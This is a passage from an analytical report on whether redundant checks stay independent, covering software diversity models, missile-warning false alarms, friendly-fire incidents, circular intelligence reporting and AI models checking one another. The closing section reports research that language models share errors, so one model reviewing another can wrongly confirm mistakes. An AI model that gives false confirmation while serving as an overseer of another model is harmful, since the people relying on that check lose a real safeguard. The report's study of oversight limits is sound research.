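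These are averages, and a particular group could do much worse. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that some groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. They also review an experiment with professional programmers in which a second version masked about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone.

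### Why separate work fails together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together without any contact between the programmers. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a given specification. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is a measure of how hard the input is. If two teams work separately, each produces a random draw from these programs, and both programs fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

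P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two teams' failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be (E[θ])², where θ is the difficulty of an input. The actual probability also includes the variance of θ, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So even teams that work in complete isolation should expect more joint failures than if their failures were independent.

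In the launcher example, suppose that 90% of ordinary vehicles are easy, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the other 10%, perhaps long trucks under camouflage nets, are hard, with a rate of 41%. The average rate is still 5%. Two separately built checks both flag an easy vehicle with probability 0.01² and a hard one with probability 0.41². Averaged over all vehicles, the joint rate is about 1.7%, nearly seven times the rate expected if their errors were independent. About 167 false reports remain after the second check, and all but one of them involve hard vehicles.

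Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical group of programs that failed in 2 of 10,000 cases on average. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion cases. If some cases were harder than others, to the degree that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, it would take 17 programs to achieve that failure rate.

Voting increases error on inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong. A majority of any group will probably fail on such an input too, and a larger group is more likely to fail than a small one. If a decoy fools 60% of the available checks, a single check chosen at random has a 60% chance of being fooled. A majority of three has about a 65% chance, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of checks grows. Eckhardt and Lee considered such inputs unlikely in ordinary software. Such inputs are a more serious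 concern in war because an enemy designs decoys to be hard for every check.

In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood applies the same reasoning to hardware whose failure probability varies with its operating environment. For example, two cameras in the same sandstorm are both more likely to fail than they would be on an average day.

### Making the checks different on purpose

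Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the methods are A and B, each input has two difficulties, θ_A(*x*) and θ_B(*x*), and the probability of joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

With two different methods, a covariance replaces the variance. It is negative when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the pair then does better than two independent checks would.

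Suppose 10% of ordinary vehicles are still hard for each check in the launcher example, but the two groups of hard vehicles don't overlap. Each check's false-alarm rate is still 5%, but their joint rate falls to 0.09%, leaving only about nine false reports.

The table compares the cases when both checks must agree. Every row assumes that each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and that the pair correctly reports 81 launchers.

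| How the false alarms overlap | Joint false-alarm rate | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different vehicles are hard for each check | 0.09% | 9 | 90% |
| Independent | 0.25% | 25 | 77% |
| Shared cause, β = 0.1 | 0.70% | 70 | 54% |
| The same vehicles are hard for both | 1.69% | 167 | 33% |
| Second check repeats half the false alarms | 2.50% | 248 | 25% |

The worst row has more than 25 times as many false reports as the best, although the individual checks are equally accurate in every row. Where a second check tends to fail therefore matters as well as how often. A check with a somewhat higher error rate may be the better choice if its errors fall on different vehicles from the first check's.

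Littlewood and colleagues note that pairing a method with a very different but much less reliable one can work worse than pairing two versions built by the better method. The model's general results favouring diversity assume that the methods are equally good on average. Designers also seldom know which cases each method is likely to get wrong. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They still expect some benefit in the usual case, because different methods are unlikely to be error-prone on exactly the same inputs.

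A second run of the same software can provide a partial check if its input changes slightly. Littlewood and colleagues cite figures showing that Tandem's fault-tolerant computers tolerated 82% of software failures by running two copies of the same software loosely coupled rather than in lockstep. Many of the faults appeared only in particular machine states, which the two copies rarely shared. But in an experiment with the Knight and Leveson programs, the chance that a program would fail again on a slightly altered input ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. By analogy, running a detector on a second image taken an hour later could remove a false alarm caused by a shadow, but would do little about one caused by a truck that looks like a launcher at any hour.

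### The defence of multi-version software

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected the implications of the Knight and Leveson experiment. So did three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. This report takes their objections from Knight and Leveson's reply, so Knight and Leveson chose which passages to quote.

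The critics argued that the students had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was small. The specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later UCLA study. Avizienis believed that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. The UCLA study seemed to support him, because the 82 faults that its teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

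Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. They added that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the teams less room to differ.

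Knight and Leveson have the better case on independence, partly because a further experiment found the same thing. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, Eckhardt and colleagues (1989), a group that included Kelly, studied 20 programs from four universities and found that these did not fail independently either. The experiment also supports the more modest claim that voting is useful, since the average failure rate fell from 0.6% for one program to 0.02% for three. Knight and Leveson never denied this. They objected to safety calculations that assumed independence, and suggested deferring the technique in critical systems that relied on such calculations.

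Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a group as failing whenever most of its programs failed, even if they gave different wrong answers. This matters for checking intelligence because a voter would detect such a disagreement and could raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has still failed if it produces no result when someone needs one.

Both positions can be right, depending on whether there is a safe default when the checks disagree. Knight and Leveson themselves describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if their results differ. Holding off a strike is a similar default when time allows. A missile-warning crew has no such default, because waiting can be as dangerous as acting.

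Joseph's point also affects how to phrase a check. If the question is whether a building is a barracks, there is only one wrong answer, so two mistaken reviewers always agree. If they have to say what the building is, one mistaken reviewer may answer "barracks" and the other "warehouse", so their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

Much of the old debate was about cost, because writing three programs takes about three times the work of writing one. Language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many programs written to the same specification, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. But the lower cost doesn't make the programs' errors less alike, and models trained on similar data may make many of the same errors.

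### How redundancy can backfire

The calculations so far assume that adding a check leaves the existing ones unchanged, which is reasonable for programs but less so for people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards might reduce security through common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation.

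Common-mode error is the problem of shared causes again, but a new component can also introduce a fault itself. Every additional guard, for example, might help a thief. If, for illustration, one guard in a thousand were disloyal, a force of 100 would have almost a 10% chance of including at least one disloyal guard. Similarly, an extra tool or database in an intelligence system can feed a false report into every later step, as the chatbot did in the case of the Chinese ship.

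Shirking, in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the problem, can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a reviewer working alone wrongly approves 5% of false reports. Two reviewers whose errors are independent still do better than one unless shirking raises each reviewer's error rate above about 22%, since 0.22² is about 0.05. That would be a remarkable increase, to more than four times the original rate. But if the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's errors, each reviewer's error rate only has to double to 10% to cancel the benefit. So shirking is most dangerous when the reviewers already share a source. Experiments on paired monitors can test whether people relax this much.

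Overcompensation means that people take greater risks because they feel protected. If a check halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, and the commander responds by approving twice as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes stays the same. An evaluation therefore has to count wrong strikes as well as measure their rate, because the rate would improve even though the number did not. If the staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike were more willing to accept a fast schedule because of that expectation, they were overcompensating.

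Sagan's article shows how backfiring can happen, but not how often it does. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can test whether the reasoning is consistent, but not how real guards behave.

Aviation is the obvious counterexample, since airliners depend on redundant engines, computers and instruments and are very safe. Common-mode errors do occur in aviation, and Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. But machines can't shirk, so the success of redundant machinery isn't evidence about shirking. Airlines do something like overcompensating when they use the reliability of modern engines to fly twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes. Regulators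 control this by approving longer distances from an airport only for aircraft and operators that qualify. The aviation record is therefore good evidence that redundant machines can work when someone limits the risks that people take in response, but weaker evidence for adding a fourth human signature to a target list.

### Can anyone show that checks are independent?

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines how aviation regulators use redundancy to judge whether complex systems are reliable enough. Downer argues that ambiguities in this reasoning lead to imperfect predictions of what redundancy will achieve in practice. One difficulty is that an engineer who multiplies two failure rates has to know that the failures are independent. The direct way to find out is to observe how often both components fail together, but in a very reliable system this happens too rarely to observe.

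Butler and Finelli at NASA also found, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the reliability such software needs, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Experiments can't justify it because the testing would take too long. According to Littlewood and colleagues, demonstrating with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. By the same reasoning, demonstrating that an airliner meets US regulators' usual target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on a single test rig.

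Airliners nevertheless appear to be about as reliable as the regulations demand. Downer accepts this in his book *Rational Accidents*, and treats civil aviation as the one technology that seems to achieve a level of reliability that tests and models alone can't guarantee. Li's personal review of the book, *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*, summarises the explanation as a cycle in which engineers collect data on faults in service, study the failures and refine the designs. On this account, redundancy contributes to safety, but engineers learn from experience where it falls short.

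Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, but Littlewood and colleagues report that the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used different processors in their redundant computers. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in systems that used diverse software. This is mildly encouraging, but such failures might have been just as rare without diversity.

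Military AI lacks much of what made this possible in aviation. Airliner designs change slowly and accumulate enormous numbers of flight hours, and investigators normally learn when an airliner has crashed. A detection model may change every few months, an enemy tries to defeat it, and a wrong identification behind the front line may never be discovered.

The task is easier in one respect, though, because checks on detections and target nominations have error rates of several percent rather than one in a billion. Testers can therefore measure how often two checks fail together, if they have enough cases with reliable reference labels. In a test on 400 ordinary vehicles, two independent checks with 5% false-alarm rates would produce one joint false alarm on average, and a pair with β = 0.1 would produce about three. Chance can easily hide that difference. With 10,000 vehicles, the expected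 numbers are 25 and 70, and chance is unlikely to hide the difference. The test set must also include hard cases in realistic proportions, because they produce most of the joint errors. If testers leave out camouflaged trucks and decoys, two checks that fail together in the field may look independent in the test.

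## How well do separate sensors and sources confirm each other?

Sensors that measure different physical effects tend to fail in different cases, so one can be used to check another. A camera records reflected light, so it doesn't work in darkness or through cloud. An imaging radar sends out its own microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud, but a metal fence or a rocky slope can return an echo that resembles a vehicle's. An infrared sensor measures heat radiation and also works at night, although thick cloud blocks most of that radiation. A decoy that looks like a real vehicle on camera may lack the heat of an engine or the radar echo of a large metal body.

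A sensor that cannot observe the target can neither confirm nor contradict another sensor's report. Suppose, for illustration, that cloud hides a site from the camera on 40% of days. A rule that requires both camera and radar to report a launcher will produce no confirmed launchers on those days, even if the radar works perfectly. Software that records "no launcher seen by camera" without recording the cloud treats a blocked view as evidence that no launcher was there.

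Combining sensors that work on different physical principles also doesn't help when neither can detect the fact in question. Radar could have confirmed that the building in Minab existed, but not that children studied there. If both sensors are aimed using the same wrong coordinate, their readings will match, but both will be of the wrong place.

### Missile warning: heat first, then radar

Missile warning has long used two kinds of sensor. Hart and Goldwater investigated the US system for the Senate Armed Services Committee and describe its design in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites detect a missile's burning motor shortly after launch. Ground radars then track the missile itself, within minutes for a submarine-launched missile and several minutes later for an intercontinental one. The rule that sensors relying on different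 physical effects must confirm a warning is called dual phenomenology.

The satellites must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also react to other sources of heat. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless sensor readings or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, none of which was an attack. Because attacks are so rare, operators need other evidence to rule out false alarms.

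Four alarms in those years led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. In one, a radar tracked a spent rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch. An infrared satellite could have helped show that there was no launch, because it would have detected no burning motor. In another, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles during troop training, and the forecast of where one might land was unusual. Infrared and radar could both confirm that the missiles were real, but neither could show that the launch was an exercise.

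### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Equipment and procedures behind the sensors caused the other two. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack because a test scenario had entered the live system. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, noticed within a minute that the display did not match the sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working, and their data supported none of the launches shown.

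Brown wrote that a conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes, but the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that eight minutes after the warning NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the six minutes are best treated as the Pentagon's figure. Fighters and an airborne command post took off, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their seats. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert.

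The exact failure remains unknown. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce it and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating and giving warning in advance.

In the next failure, which involved no test data, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles at about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, and 200 missiles 18 seconds later. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within about two minutes of the first reading, SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines. More false missile warnings then appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, with missile counts that did not match.

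The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, traces the false readings to a small computer that converted NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD kept these lines open with a constant stream of messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could truthfully report no attack while other posts were receiving reports of hundreds of missiles.

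Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The officers could check the sensors because the satellites and the main radars for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts. This separate route mattered as much as having both heat and radar sensors. If all the sensor data had passed through NORAD's message system, one bad chip could have corrupted both kinds of evidence. The protection was weaker for intercontinental missiles, because the radars that tracked them reported only to NORAD.

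The evidence against the alarm arrived at once, but the response took much longer to end. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the events from declassified documents. According to one NORAD account, NORAD issued an all-clear about three minutes after the first reading, but the threat assessment conference ended only after 32 minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so in a real attack the first warheads would have landed before the conference ended.

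On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. NORAD formally declared that there was no attack after three and a half minutes, but SAC had started its bombers' engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the error and took no irreversible step. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, since bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. Podvig grants that this step was arguably reversible, but finds no reasonable explanation for holding the threat assessment conference. He argues that the officers gave great weight to random numbers on a screen even though they had sensor data showing no attack. He is more convincing about the procedures, especially on 6 June, when everyone knew that the equipment was producing errors. But the bomber alert shows that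 it can be sensible to act on a single unconfirmed source by taking steps that are easy to undo while the second check runs.

NORAD removed missile numbers from the line-testing message and installed a display of outgoing messages. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers at any sign of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before doing so. Brown also told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

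### The false alarms of 1983 and 1995

On the night of 26 September 1983, software at a Soviet command centre reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the crew tested the equipment and found no malfunction. They then looked at the picture from the satellite sensors. It did not confirm the launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm.

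This second check used the same satellites as the first, so it was not dual phenomenology. It could still expose a software error, and an investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. But it would have done little to reveal a fault in the sensor. Radars could have supplied separate evidence, but only after the missiles had risen above the radars' horizon, and the Soviet Union had no radars stationed far forward.

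Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, expected a real one to involve far more missiles, and distrusted a new system known for false alarms. In effect, he took the base rate into account. His reasoning was sound, but it would have misled him if the United States had begun an attack with a few missiles.

Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is exaggerated. Soviet procedure was normally to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch, and higher command centres would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. He also describes an earlier alarm, similar to the American one of 1979. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Soviet Far East ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting official without telling his superiors. The alarm about a simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, and the warning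 army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 was different because a Russian early-warning radar had detected a real rocket, a Norwegian research vehicle much larger than any launched from that site before. An infrared sensor watching the launch site would have detected the burning motor, so agreement between two sensors that rely on different physical effects could have strengthened the mistaken alarm. The useful second source was Norway's advance notice of the launch. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the notice never reached the radar's operators.

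Satellites could also help by showing that nobody has launched missiles, which Forden and colleagues argue has been their main use in such alarms. In 1995, a lack of launches from American missile fields would have been evidence against a large attack, whatever the rocket from Norway was.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* gives the standard version, in which President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was active and he conferred with advisers before concluding that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Podvig found no disinterested, knowledgeable source to confirm this, but did find some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the next day. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) cites a former Russian diplomat in support of the briefcase story, but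 agrees that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake. The rocket fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch.

| False alarm | Second source | What it showed | Time to resolve | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Direct data from satellites and radars | No launches | Under six minutes, according to Brown | Test data in the live system, after the sensors |
| 3 June 1980 | Direct sensor data and a call to NORAD | No launches | Early denial by NORAD, but 32 minutes to end the conference | Message equipment, after the sensors |
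| September 1983 | Picture from the same satellites | No visible launch | Minutes; exact time uncertain | Software that processed the satellite signal |
| January 1995 | Norway's advance notice | A research launch | At most about 24 minutes in the usual account | The notice apparently never reached the operators |

### What AI would change in the warning chain

Officials often promise to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Podvig cites one such statement by Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, but notes that people already make these decisions using information that computers have processed. Such a promise therefore doesn't limit how software may process warning information before people see it.

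Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the question if nobody there knew how the program had produced the assessment. The faulty chip's output was nonsense, which helped the officers recognize the false alarm. A program trained to describe attacks could produce a false but coherent description, and if it sent the same one to every post, the posts would agree. Of the three clues the officers had in June 1980, only the direct sensor data would remain.

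Fusion software combines data from several sensors into one picture, which makes the raw data easier to overlook. In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic imagines software that combines radar, thermal and overhead images and labels a convoy hostile with 92% confidence. The convoy turns out to be allied troops in unmarked vehicles. A single score doesn't show whether the three sensors agreed or one outweighed the others, or that none of them measured allegiance.

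The scenario is invented, but the US Army is already developing this kind of technology. In March 2024 it gave Palantir a $178.4 million contract for ten prototype vehicles that fuse sensor data, under a programme called TITAN. Ruzic wants displays to show when each sensor last updated and which sources contributed. An operator would also need access to the separate readings, as SAC needed its direct line to the satellites.

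### Aircraft that could not prove they were friendly

In missile warning, if the second sensor detects nothing, that is evidence against an attack. Air defence often works the other way round. A crew may treat an aircraft that sends no friendly signal as a threat, so a broken identification system can make a friendly aircraft look like an enemy.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the fleet. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also fired a missile at a second Super Hornet, but the missile deactivated before impact. The Navy published its investigation in December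 2025 (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025).

The ship had several ways to recognise friendly aircraft. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Link 16, a military data network, lets ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Both had been unreliable for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Link 16 went down for about three hours that evening, and the crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" rather than "friendly". Investigators cited "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly.

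Task & Purpose also reports a deficiency in the ship's system for precisely locating and identifying friendly participants. Such systems normally send their reports over Link 16, so they offer little extra protection when that network fails. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed shortly before the engagements, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

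The Washington Times (2025) reports that operators changed shifts as the jets returned, and that the new ones did not know about the IFF malfunction. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should still have identified the aircraft as friendly. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the carrier group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that colleagues did not press their objections hard enough.

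Suppose, as an invented example, that friendly aircraft answer a working IFF system 98% of the time and missiles never answer. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If Link 16 is just as reliable and fails independently, silence on both is 2,500 times as likely from a missile. But if both systems are down, every friendly aircraft is silent too, so silence is no evidence of a missile. A crew that believes both systems are working will still treat the silence as 2,500 times as likely from a missile.

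In November 1979, officers knew that the satellites and radars were working normally, so they could trust the lack of detections. Gettysburg's watch team did not know whether its sensors were. A display for either task therefore needs to show the health of each sensor along with its reading.

The US Patriot air-defence system made similar errors in 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery had not loaded the codes for one mode of identification friend or foe (IFF), and the Tornado's own IFF had probably failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, which made it harder to check the target against the wider air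 picture. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

Ruzic argues that the Tornado error was confined to one battery, whereas an AI error would recur wherever the same model runs. He is right that a shared model can cause the same error in several batteries, so asking a second battery for confirmation helps little if it would classify the same radar track in the same way. But he overstates the contrast, because Patriot batteries also shared software and procedures, and the second loss came ten days after the first.

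### Counting the same evidence twice

Sensor networks can also make one observation look like several. Suppose two sensors estimate a vehicle's position along a road, and each estimate has a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so with distances in metres the typical error is 2 metres. If *c* is the covariance of the two errors, the average of the estimates has variance

(4 + 4 + 2*c*)/4 = 2 + *c*/2.

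If the errors are independent, *c* is 0 and the variance falls to 2. If the second estimate is a copy of the first, *c* is 4 and the variance stays at 4, but software that assumes independence will still calculate a variance of 2. Given ten copies of one estimate, it will calculate 0.4, a tenth of the true variance.

Evidence can be duplicated by accident. One ship sends its estimate of a position to a second ship, which combines it with its own estimate and sends the result back. If the first ship treats the reply as new evidence, it counts its original observation twice. After a few more exchanges, both ships can become very confident about the position even though neither has measured it again.

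Engineers have a cautious rule for cases in which they don't know how the errors are related. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced it in 1997 as covariance intersection. For independent estimates with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, the usual method adds their precisions, 1/*P*₁ and 1/*P*₂. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead:

1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂, where ω lies between 0 and 1.

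If both variances are 4, the combined variance is 4 for any ω. The rule gives no improvement because one estimate might be a copy of the other. If each original variance is large enough to cover the real error, the combined variance is too, however closely the errors are related.

The rule is more useful when each sensor is good at something different. Suppose a radar measures a vehicle's distance with variance 1 and its sideways position with variance 9, and a camera does the reverse. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in each direction, for a total of 3.6, compared with 10 for either sensor alone. Treating the sensors as independent would lower the variance to 0.9 in each direction, but that figure understates the uncertainty if they aren't independent.

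Records of what went into each estimate allow a more exact answer, because analysts can use all the new information without counting shared information twice. Suppose two analysts each combine the same old report with a new observation of their own. The report and the two observations each have a variance of 8 and independent errors, so each analyst's estimate has a variance of 4. Counting the old report only once gives a total precision of 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/8 = 3/8, which is a variance of about 2.7. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a variance of 2, and covariance intersection would give 4.

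### Curveball and circular reporting

Intelligence agencies have the same problem with human sources. In circular reporting, a claim passes through several agencies or publications and comes back looking like independent confirmation. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false. Five independent reports would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 3⁵, or 243, while five versions of one report would multiply them by only 3.

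The case of the Iraqi source known as Curveball shows how one person's story can seem to be confirmed by many reports. He reached Germany in 1999 and told its foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly a hundred reports based on them, although American officers had almost no direct access to him. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no such factories. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that nearly all the American intelligence on the alleged factories had come from Curveball.

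When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited the main source and three others. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of those three, an Iraqi defector, a fabricator, but the speech still included his account. Analysts thus had one prolific source they could hardly question, and apparent support from a man their own government had discredited.

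A provenance record could expose both problems. It lists where each claim came from, when the original observation was made, and which people or programs changed it afterwards. A reader can trace each report to its origin and count the origins instead of the reports. Most of the reports on mobile factories would have traced back to the same man. With such a record, commanders could have seen that the key claim in the false report about the Chinese ship came from a chatbot. When an agency discredits a source, it can also use the record to find every later assessment that relied on that source and warn its readers.

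Secrecy makes these records hard to keep. Agencies hide the names of their sources, even from allies, so two agencies may unknowingly quote the same person. A shared code number for each source would reveal the overlap without revealing the name, but the agencies would first have to recognise that they were dealing with the same person. Provenance records also miss contact that nobody recorded, such as two informants repeating the same rumour. Even a complete trail to a single witness shows only that the claim depends on him, and checking whether he is telling the truth requires evidence from another source.

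## Can one AI model check another?

A second AI model can catch mistakes that are unique to the first, but it will usually miss mistakes they share, and many current models make the same ones. A reviewing model can catch more if it fetches new evidence about the target, because a recent photograph may contradict an answer that every model agrees on.

### Designs, claims and measurements

The simplest design is a vote. Several detectors examine the same image, software groups overlapping boxes with the same label, and a rule determines which groups to keep. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) tests three rules, which keep an object if at least one detector reports it, if all of them do, or if at least half do (consensus voting).

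Another design has one model read a second model's output and approve, correct or reject it. US Army Pacific has experimented with this. Its director of fires, Colonel John Harvey, described putting an AI agent inside the decision loop to help identify friend or foe (Osborn, 2025). He said that people have to train the agent and keep updating its algorithm, and that if a human makes the decision to shoot, a human can also monitor the agent. Osborn suggests that such agents could make decisions faster and more accurate, but gives no test results and doesn't explain whether the agent uses different sensor data from the system it checks.

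A model can also compare a target file with newer imagery and public records. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the Minab strike. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that is the nearest public example of such a check. A person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it looks for facts that would disqualify a target and flags errors that human reviewers may have missed.

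The claim that the function has already caught some anomalies comes without figures, so it is unclear how many the function missed. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 targets, and 10 of those 50 turn out to be wrongly classified. The function is a very good check if the full list contained 11 wrong classifications, but a poor one if it contained 100.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

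Researchers outside the military have measured much more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

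When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Comparing two models' answers reveals a joint failure only when the wrong answers differ, so on Helm about 60% of joint failures would look like confirmation of the answer.

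Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and architectures. Using a model from a different supplier does not guarantee an independent check. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

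This measure has a gap, because it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers all the questions:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to the probabilities it assigns. The expected agreement is the chance that they would do so, given their accuracies, if they were independent and spread their wrong answers evenly. In an invented example, two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), or 65.3% in all. If they actually agree 75% of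 the time, κ is about 0.28. A κ of 0 would mean they agree no more often than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers didn't establish its cause. If the trend continues, buying two of the best available models will provide less diversity than it used to.

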